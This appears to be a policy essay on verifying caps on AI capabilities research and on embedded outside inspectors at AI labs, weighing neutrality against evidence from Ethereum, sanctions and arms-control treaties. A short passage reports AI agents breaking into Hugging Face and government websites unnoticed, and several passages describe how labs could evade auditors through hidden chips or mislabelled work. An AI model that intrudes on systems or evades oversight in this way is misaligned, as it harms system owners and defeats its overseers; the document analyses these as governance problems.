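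In one example, a company with no limit spends 64 percent of its compute on capabilities research, 19 percent on serving customers, 4 percent on classifiers that detect misuse and 4 percent on other research, while 7 percent is idle. The remaining 2 percent serves customers whose conversations feed back into training, so it also counts as capabilities work and brings that total to 66 percent. If the company slows down, capabilities work falls to 20 percent and serving customers rises to 51 percent.

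In the blog version of the plan, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that a 15 percent cap on capabilities work, starting in January 2027, would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year. They think that delay is most likely too short to prevent a disaster, and would use it to put Plan A or Plan S in place. They say they published quickly and aren't very confident in any particular detail.

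Other limits would need similar checks. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out that an auditor has to confirm both that the visible chips do what the company claims and that the company has no hidden ones. Otherwise, a company under a 60-day wait could run the new model on machines the auditor didn't know about.

### The hours are easy to count, but the label isn't

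A chip-hour is a physical quantity, so an auditor can check the log against the number of chips and the electricity they use. The conversion rate between chips still needs watching, because companies use several kinds and somebody has to decide how many H100-hours each is worth. Suppose a company does its research on one kind of chip and serves customers on another, and actually uses 18 percent of its compute for capabilities. If the conversion rate undervalues the research chips by a fifth, the company will report 14.9 percent and come in under the cap. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their rates, so a rival could spot this.

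Classification is much harder. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities as capabilities research, even if it also makes AI safer, but they concede that the category is hard to define and that "there are many edge cases". For example, training a model to follow long instructions more faithfully makes it less likely to do something its user has forbidden, and also makes it a better product. This is capabilities research under their definition, but a company close to its cap would have a strong incentive to call it safety research.

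They argue that the exact boundary doesn't matter much as long as nothing on the permitted side gives capabilities a large boost. That may be enough to slow AI down, but it isn't enough for neutrality. Each borderline decision frees or uses up part of a particular company's allowance, and an outsider can't tell whether the auditor treated that company's rival the same way.

Publishing a sample of projects helps less than it seems to. Suppose other research takes up 11 percent of a company's compute, as in the slowed-down example, and one eleventh of that research is mislabelled capabilities work. A random sample of 30 of these projects, weighted by compute, has about a 94 percent chance of including at least one mislabelled project. But readers have to recognise such a project from a short description that the company wrote. If they recognise one time in ten, the chance that they catch any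 mislabelled project in a given report is about 24 percent.

Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their plan isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since it would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They think further measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using the legal limit of 15 percent could be using 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than the law allowed. Legislators could lower the cap to allow for the error, but honest companies would then do less research than dishonest ones.

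A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also affects companies of different sizes differently. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million H100s could use 150,000 for this research, while one with 100,000 could use only 15,000, so the larger company would keep its tenfold advantage.

Lifland would like the public to see the figures but regards verification by auditors as the essential part. Credible neutrality also requires publication. Six percentages every two weeks reveal little about how a company trains its models, but Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists information about compute among the things the company considers too commercially sensitive to share publicly. A law would probably have to require disclosure from every large developer at once, so that no company had to go first.

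### Inspectors already inside the companies

Some inspectors are already at work. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six people would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto publication of METR's conclusions but can require METR to remove certain sensitive information.

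Anthropic cut most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment. But METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that nothing redacted was important to its conclusions, apart from a few cases it noted. The November assessment covered how quickly Anthropic was improving its models, which is what its competitors would most like to know and what a regulator would need to know to enforce a limit on the pace of AI.

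An inspector can still tell the public things it would not otherwise learn. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the same report, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and accepted that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In May METR (2026) had also said publicly that one of Anthropic's risk reports didn't adequately support its conclusion.

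OpenAI's arrangements are tighter. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its agreement. Its staff get six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December, to study how well the company tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. They can see the models' unedited reasoning, but they can't publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and OpenAI can ask them to remove other non-public information.

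OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers access at "employee level". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive, and Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but thinks OpenAI has retreated from the pledge. The ban on discussing internal models is a serious gap, because Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant for those models.

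### Who chooses, pays and can silence the inspector?

In both arrangements, the company chose its inspector. OpenAI also approves each member of Transluce's team and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It has sensible reasons to screen people, such as security and conflicts of interest, but it could also use this power to reject the most persistent inspectors. Transluce will publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which is a useful safeguard. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the limits of its four-month project in public.

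Inspectors can work without a company's money and still depend on it in other ways. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took none from Anthropic for its November assessment, though it did get free use of AI models. When METR investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, it used AI to get through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them very long. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR repeatedly had to ask OpenAI to raise its usage limit, from 40 million to 400 million word fragments a minute. A less cooperative company could have slowed the investigation by refusing.

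SE Gyges, who wants governments to supervise the largest training runs, argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR can't be a meaningful check at all. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to people at AI companies, and argues that an accountant with such ties would have to step aside. He also says METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR's public criticism of Anthropic in May is some evidence against the worry about social ties, but the point about authority is harder to answer. Criticism of a report does the company little harm, and nobody yet knows whether Anthropic would keep the inspectors if their findings were about to block an important release.

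The companies have a fair reason to be careful about whom they let in. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through a connection it had exposed by mistake. METR (2026) believes the attackers got no sensitive information but treated both incidents as near-misses. Since METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, a successful attack on it could expose the secrets of two competitors.

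The White House accord of 29 September 2026 extends outside auditing to more companies, but it does even less to inform the public. Its signatories call it "morally binding". Each company hires an external auditor, who reports to an independent committee. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that this committee is the company's own board of directors, as Mark Zuckerberg explained afterwards. No public authority receives the reports or can impose sanctions. A board may well fix a problem it learns about, but competitors and citizens would have no way of knowing whether it had.

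A law could make these arrangements more neutral without making every file public. A public authority could keep a list of qualified inspectors and assign them by public lottery, so that no company could pick a friendly one. A company could object to an inspector on security grounds, but it would have to explain why to the authority. The levy that would fund model tests could also pay for the inspectors and the computing they need. A judge with security clearance could decide whether a company may remove something from a report. Under OpenAI's current terms, disputes go to its executives and then to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which makes the final decision.

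The lottery would work badly at first, because few organisations have the necessary skills. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are already changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. With only four or five qualified groups, every company would soon know all the inspectors. Each additional group would be another place secrets could leak from.

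### Checkable by rivals, hidden from citizens

An inspection regime can allow rivals to check each other while keeping everyone else out. Suppose the United States and China inspect each other's data centres and agree to keep the details secret. Each has a strong motive to find cheating and the technical staff to do it. If neither complains for several years, a citizen of either country has some reason to believe that both are complying, which might be enough to prevent a race.

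If rivals inspect each other and neither complains, that is much weaker evidence that the regime is neutral than that both are complying. Rivals watch for violations that hurt them and may overlook the rest. Two governments might both exempt their armies or use the inspections to watch their own citizens. Two leading AI companies that audited each other might both prefer a definition of "capabilities research" that covered a newcomer's work but not their own. The lack of complaints would then mean only that the rivals were satisfied with the arrangement, and countries and companies outside it could not tell this from fair enforcement.

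Much of an inspection can be public, which matters because a secret inspection can't give ordinary citizens the visible fairness that Buterin asked for. Governments could publish the rule, the code that runs the checks, the number of inspections at each company, the requests companies refused and every exemption. The training data, model weights and tests for biological weapons could stay private. Countries outside a treaty, or a company's critics, could also nominate some of the inspectors, because someone who distrusts both the US and Chinese governments may still believe an inspector whom neither chose.

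Citizens also benefit from evidence that outsiders can collect without permission. In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its agents had gained access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to Görgen, the company hadn't noticed, and outside researchers at Transluce discovered it weeks before the embedded pilot existed. Such research can catch a model misbehaving on the open internet, but it can't measure how much compute a company is using to train its next model.

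## Does neutrality win acceptance? Evidence from blockchains and arms control

Governments give up some secrecy or freedom when they assign inspectors by lottery, publish every exemption or surrender the power to adjust a cap. Buterin thinks this is worthwhile because visible fairness keeps strangers committed to a rule. If people accept lopsided rules just as readily, governments could skip these measures. Ethereum's history and two arms control treaties offer some evidence, much of which fits poorly with Buterin's view.

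### The theft that Ethereum reversed

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on Ethereum, and its investors voted on how to spend the money. It held about 15 percent of all ether, according to *Collective intelligence and the blockchain* (2021). In June 2016 somebody exploited a flaw in its code and took about 30 percent of the fund's ether, or roughly 4.5 percent of all ether. Ethereum's rules treated the withdrawals as valid. Fortune (2016) reported that no authority could simply return the money, though a group of friendly hackers "stole" some of it back.

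The developers' remedy was a hard fork, a change to a blockchain's rules that splits the ledger in two if some participants refuse it. Wilcke (2016) published the specification in *To fork or not to fork* five days before the fork. It listed The DAO's account and a set of related accounts. At block 1,920,000, the software would move all the ether in them to a new account, from which investors could withdraw 1 ether for every 100 DAO tokens. The fork moved about 12 million ether, and Buterin (2016) described it in *Hard Fork Completed* as an "irregular state change".

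The fork plainly breached the standard that Buterin set out four years later. The rule named particular accounts, and the people who wrote it knew who had won and who had lost. The process was more open, since anyone could read the code, and an online poll weighted by ether holdings decided whether the most popular Ethereum software would adopt the fork by default. About 87 percent of the votes favoured it, according to *Initial Crypto-asset Offerings (ICOs), tokenization and corporate governance* (2019), and roughly 85 percent of miners followed. Those figures probably overstate the enthusiasm for the fork, because large holders had more votes and miners who accepted the default ended up on the new chain.

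The dissenters kept the old ledger running as Ethereum Classic. In its founding notice, Ethereum Classic (2016) objected to the "DAO bailout" and promised to reject later changes that broke "the key principles of openness, neutrality and immutability". A month later, in a declaration of independence, it promised a blockchain "truly free from censorship, fraud or third party interference". As Buterin (2016) explained in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned coins on both chains. People could therefore choose between the more neutral ledger and the less neutral one at almost no cost.

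Most users chose the forked chain, Ethereum, over the more neutral Ethereum Classic. In 2021 Ethereum was still the second most valuable cryptocurrency, far ahead of Ethereum Classic. This is the closest thing to a direct test of Buterin's claim, and the result went against it. But the test wasn't fair, because the Ethereum Foundation put its staff and money behind the forked chain, which also kept the name and most of the applications. A user who cared about neutrality might still have preferred the chain with working software.

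People may also have tolerated the fork because they expected it to happen only once. Three years later, The Defiant reported a poll about reversing a hypothetical new theft, in which 63 percent of almost 14,600 respondents said "intervention is never ok". The community had already faced a similar request. In November 2017 a bug froze about 500,000 ether in wallets made by the company Parity, and the owners asked for a software change to release it, which Ethereum never adopted. The refusal kept the rules stable, but it also meant that two groups of victims were treated in opposite ways, which would be hard to explain to the owners of the frozen wallets. In its 2026 mandate, the Ethereum Foundation says that no social layer should override the protocol's guarantees "lightly", which leaves room for another exception.

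### Sanctions and the contents of a block

Tornado Cash, another program on Ethereum, hides who paid whom. Users deposit a standard amount, such as 1 ether, into a shared pool, and anyone with the right secret key can later withdraw it to a different account. North Korean hackers sent it money from a theft of more than $600 million. On 8 August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from dealing with it, as the New York Fed's *How Censorship Resistant Are Decentralized Systems?* (2025) recounts.

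Ethereum's rules treated transactions that broke the sanctions like any others. But people decide what goes into a block. Firms called builders assemble most blocks, services called relays pass them on, and a validator (the successor to the miner) chooses one to add to the ledger. Several relays began to filter out the forbidden transactions. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (2023) found that relays that promised to filter at first supplied more than 80 percent of the blocks built in this way, though all of them let some forbidden transactions through.

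The share later dropped to 27 percent, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*. MEV Watch, a dashboard that promotes neutral relays to validators, currently attributes about 39 percent of deliveries to filtering relays. That doesn't necessarily mean filtering has increased, because more than one relay can deliver the same block, and the dashboard now counts a large relay as filtering, which the 2022 data did not do. Without that relay, the figure would be about 26 percent.

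Even at their peak, these refusals only delayed transactions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds. If 80 percent of blocks exclude a transaction, it waits five blocks on average, or about a minute. At 27 percent, it waits about 16 seconds. A transaction would stay out permanently only if every validator refused it.

Some large validators seem to have given up money to keep accepting Tornado Cash transactions. The New York Fed studied the ten largest validators up to the end of 2023. The top two, with about 40 percent of blocks between them, kept choosing blocks that contained these transactions, although such blocks paid 15 to 23 percent less in fees. Others consistently avoided them, so compliance was evidently possible. This is the best evidence in either episode that people will give up money for neutrality. But neutrality may also depend on very few people. From August 2023,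 a single builder produced nearly all the blocks with Tornado Cash transactions that the top two accepted, and builders, unlike validators, changed their behaviour as the law changed.

The program lost users even though its code was neutral. *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (2025), which tracked deposits and withdrawals on three blockchains until June 2025, found that use fell sharply after the sanctions and that the pools for large sums emptied first. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its authority, because code that nobody can alter isn't the "property" of a foreign person, as the law firm Paul Hastings explains. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to the U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Notice* (2025) to a Texas court, but activity did not recover. Users apparently worried about how banks, exchanges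 and prosecutors would treat them, even though the code still treated everyone alike.

Ethereum's developers now plan to stop relying on the goodwill of a few validators. *Hegotá*, a page about a future upgrade, describes a rule under which a committee of validators lists transactions that the block builder must include. The upgrade has no date, and neither does the full launch of the one before it, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). More than four years after the sanctions, the protocol still doesn't enforce the neutrality that its community claims for it.

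An AI limit would be much more fragile than Ethereum's openness, because one developer can defeat it. A few stubborn validators were enough to keep Ethereum open to everyone, since a transaction needs only one validator willing to include it in a block. The behaviour of two principled validators is therefore encouraging for blockchains, but it is weak evidence about whether ten competing AI companies would keep to a cap.

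### An unequal treaty and an equal one

Arms control is closer to the problem of limiting AI, because the parties are governments and the rule forbids something they might want. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gives a special status to any state that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China qualified. The definition names no states, but the diplomats who chose the date knew which ones would qualify. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has no such class, and every member must declare and destroy its chemical weapons.

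| | NPT | CWC |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1970 | 1997 |
| Members | About 190 | 193 |
| Main duty | Five states keep their weapons but must negotiate disarmament in good faith; the others may not acquire any | All members destroy their weapons and never make more |
| Inspections | Inspectors check all nuclear material in the other states; the five choose which civilian sites to open | Inspectors visit declared sites in every member; any member can demand a search of a suspicious site in another |
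| Main breaches | Secret weapons work in Iraq, Libya and North Korea; breaches of inspection duties by Syria and Iran | Syria's use of sarin and chlorine after joining; nerve agent attacks that Western governments blame on Russia, which denies them |
| States outside | India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan never joined; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 | Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan never signed; Israel signed but hasn't ratified |

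The NPT is visibly unequal, yet it has almost as many members as the CWC, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. Visible equality therefore isn't necessary for acceptance. The NPT has probably also worked fairly well. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and nine have them today. The CWC's members had destroyed all their declared stockpiles by July 2023, which is a great achievement, but the treaty's equal duties didn't stop a member from gassing its own citizens.

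The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) had 188 members about twelve years after it took effect, whereas the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) took roughly thirty years to reach a similar number. France and China joined the NPT only in 1992, even though it gives them privileges. Buterin would predict that the CWC would spread faster, but it also opened for signature just after the Cold War, when governments were joining many treaties.

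Resentment of the NPT has lasted. Many members complain that the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty that bans nuclear weapons for all countries, but all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks. Most of the dissatisfied members have nonetheless remained in the NPT. The less durable Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 fixed the tonnage of American, British and Japanese battleships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers took this as an insult, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. By then its government also wanted an empire, so an equal ratio might not have saved the treaty.

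The CWC isn't entirely equal in practice either. Under its rules, a government must accept a search that another member demands unless three quarters of the convention's 41-member council vote within twelve hours to stop it. But the US law implementing the convention allows the president to refuse such a search on national security grounds. No member had demanded such a search by 2025, so this power was untested. Developing countries have also complained about the Australia Group, an informal club of mostly rich exporters that restricts sales of chemicals even to some governments in good standing under the CWC.

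### Why else would a government sign?

States had several reasons to accept the NPT that had nothing to do with its fairness. West Germany and Japan could forgo nuclear weapons more easily because the United States had promised to defend them. Members got help with civilian nuclear power. The great powers also pressured states that hesitated. South Korea, for example, ratified the treaty in 1975 while Washington was pressing it to give up the means of making a bomb. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that the treaty works as a bargain between the superpowers, which both gained from keeping other states from getting nuclear weapons and therefore cooperated to enforce it.

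Self-interest also affects whether a state joins the NPT. A country with no nuclear programme gives up nothing by joining, and gains if its neighbours join too. Most members are in that position, so their signatures are weak evidence that they think the terms are fair.

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) treats its members equally, but it also took incentives and threats to get some countries to join. Members restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members, which gave American chemical companies a reason to lobby for ratification. Syria joined in 2013 only after the United States threatened to bomb it over a sarin attack near Damascus, and it later used chemical weapons again. A government that joins because of a threat has no particular reason to care whether the rules treat it the same as everyone else.

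Belfield (2024) proposes a similar incentive for AI in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. His "Secure Chips Agreement" would bar states from importing advanced chips unless an international agency had certified their regulation of frontier AI. He points out that this incentive could be stronger than the nuclear one. Each of the goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in AI chip production have only one to three suppliers.

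This could win many signatures without convincing anyone that the rule was fair. But the countries that make the chips would face less pressure than those that buy them, and a buyer that learned to make its own would lose its main reason to comply. Belfield also admits that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved a lot, as they since have. He expects such institutions to take years or decades to build, which is about how long the NPT took.

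### Fair treatment by police, inspectors and negotiators

Psychologists have tested a related idea on individuals. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. People who thought the authorities were legitimate were more likely to say that they obeyed the law. That belief depended mainly on whether police and courts had treated them fairly, and less on whether they had won. Fair treatment included a chance to be heard, politeness and neutral decisions.

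These were correlations, and people reported their own obedience. Law-abiding people may view the police more favorably to begin with. Experiments have since given mixed results. In Queensland, Lorraine Mazerolle and colleagues randomly assigned 60 roadside breath-testing operations to normal practice or to a script in which officers told drivers, among other things, that they had not been singled out. Drivers who heard the script rated the police as fairer and more legitimate, though only about 13 percent of drivers returned the survey. Sarah MacQueen and Ben Bradford tried a similar approach in Scotland and found no such gain, with drivers there, if anything, slightly less satisfied.

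A larger American trial, described in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (David Weisburd and colleagues, 2022), measured crime as well as opinion. It covered 120 high-crime places in three cities, and officers in half of them had a week's training in fair treatment. Those officers made over 60 percent fewer arrests than the others, and reported crime in their areas was 14 percent lower. But residents didn't rate the police as significantly more legitimate. The training seems to have helped, though perhaps not through the belief in fairness that Tyler's theory relies on.

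A treaty negotiator can't use a 14 percent change in street crime to estimate how much an equal cap would reduce cheating. A driver who meets one officer for a few minutes has little to gain from arguing, but an AI company has lawyers, investors and rivals, and its managers might lose their jobs if they passed up a profitable loophole because the regulator had treated them politely. Tyler's subjects also judged how officials behaved towards them, whereas Buterin's test concerns the design of a rule, which many of the people it governs will never read.

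Research on organisations is thinner but points in a similar direction. In *Trust and Compliance* (1994), John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai found that Australian nursing homes improved more by the next inspection when inspectors had treated their managers as trustworthy. In *Distributive Justice and the Durability of Peace Agreements* (2011), Daniel Druckman and Cecilia Albin compared 16 civil war settlements and concluded that equal terms helped peace last in difficult conditions. A comparison of 16 cases can't rule out that the sides that agreed to equal terms were already more ready for peace. Still, governments and rebel movements resemble the parties to an AI treaty more than Scottish motorists do.

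### Whose acceptance matters for AI?

Two treaties with nearly universal membership, one equal and one unequal, give little evidence about whether neutrality wins acceptance. Suppose one theory holds that neutrality matters a lot, so an equal treaty has an 80 percent chance of nearly universal membership and an unequal one has 40 percent. A second theory holds that neutrality makes no difference and both have a 60 percent chance. The chance that both treaties succeed is 32 percent on the first theory (0.8 × 0.4) and 36 percent on the second (0.6 × 0.6). Someone who initially thought the two theories equally likely should now give the first about 47 percent. This calculation also assumes that the treaties are comparable, though one concerns the most powerful weapon ever built and the other a weapon that many generals had come to regard as unreliable.

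Neutrality isn't necessary for wide acceptance, as the NPT and the DAO fork show, and it doesn't guarantee that members will comply, as Syria showed. An unequal proposal such as MIRI's draft treaty could therefore attract many members, but it would need to offer them something in return, as the NPT did, and its backers should expect decades of complaints.

The number of members is a poor measure of an AI treaty, because most countries couldn't train a frontier model if they tried. States with the means to refuse are better evidence, and India is the best example. It has always rejected the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory, and in 1998 its future foreign minister, Jaswant Singh, called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid". But in 1996 India ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, which holds all members to the same rules. It then declared a stockpile of chemical weapons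 that it had previously denied having, and finished destroying it in 2009.

India had other motives. Its rival China had nuclear weapons, and chemical weapons would have been a poor substitute for them. India might have rejected an equal nuclear treaty as well, especially if it doubted that China would disarm. But a limit on AI depends on the consent of a few governments and companies that, like India, can build what it forbids and are proud enough to resent a lesser status. Equal terms probably help more in persuading them than in persuading the other 180 countries, whose signatures are easier to get.
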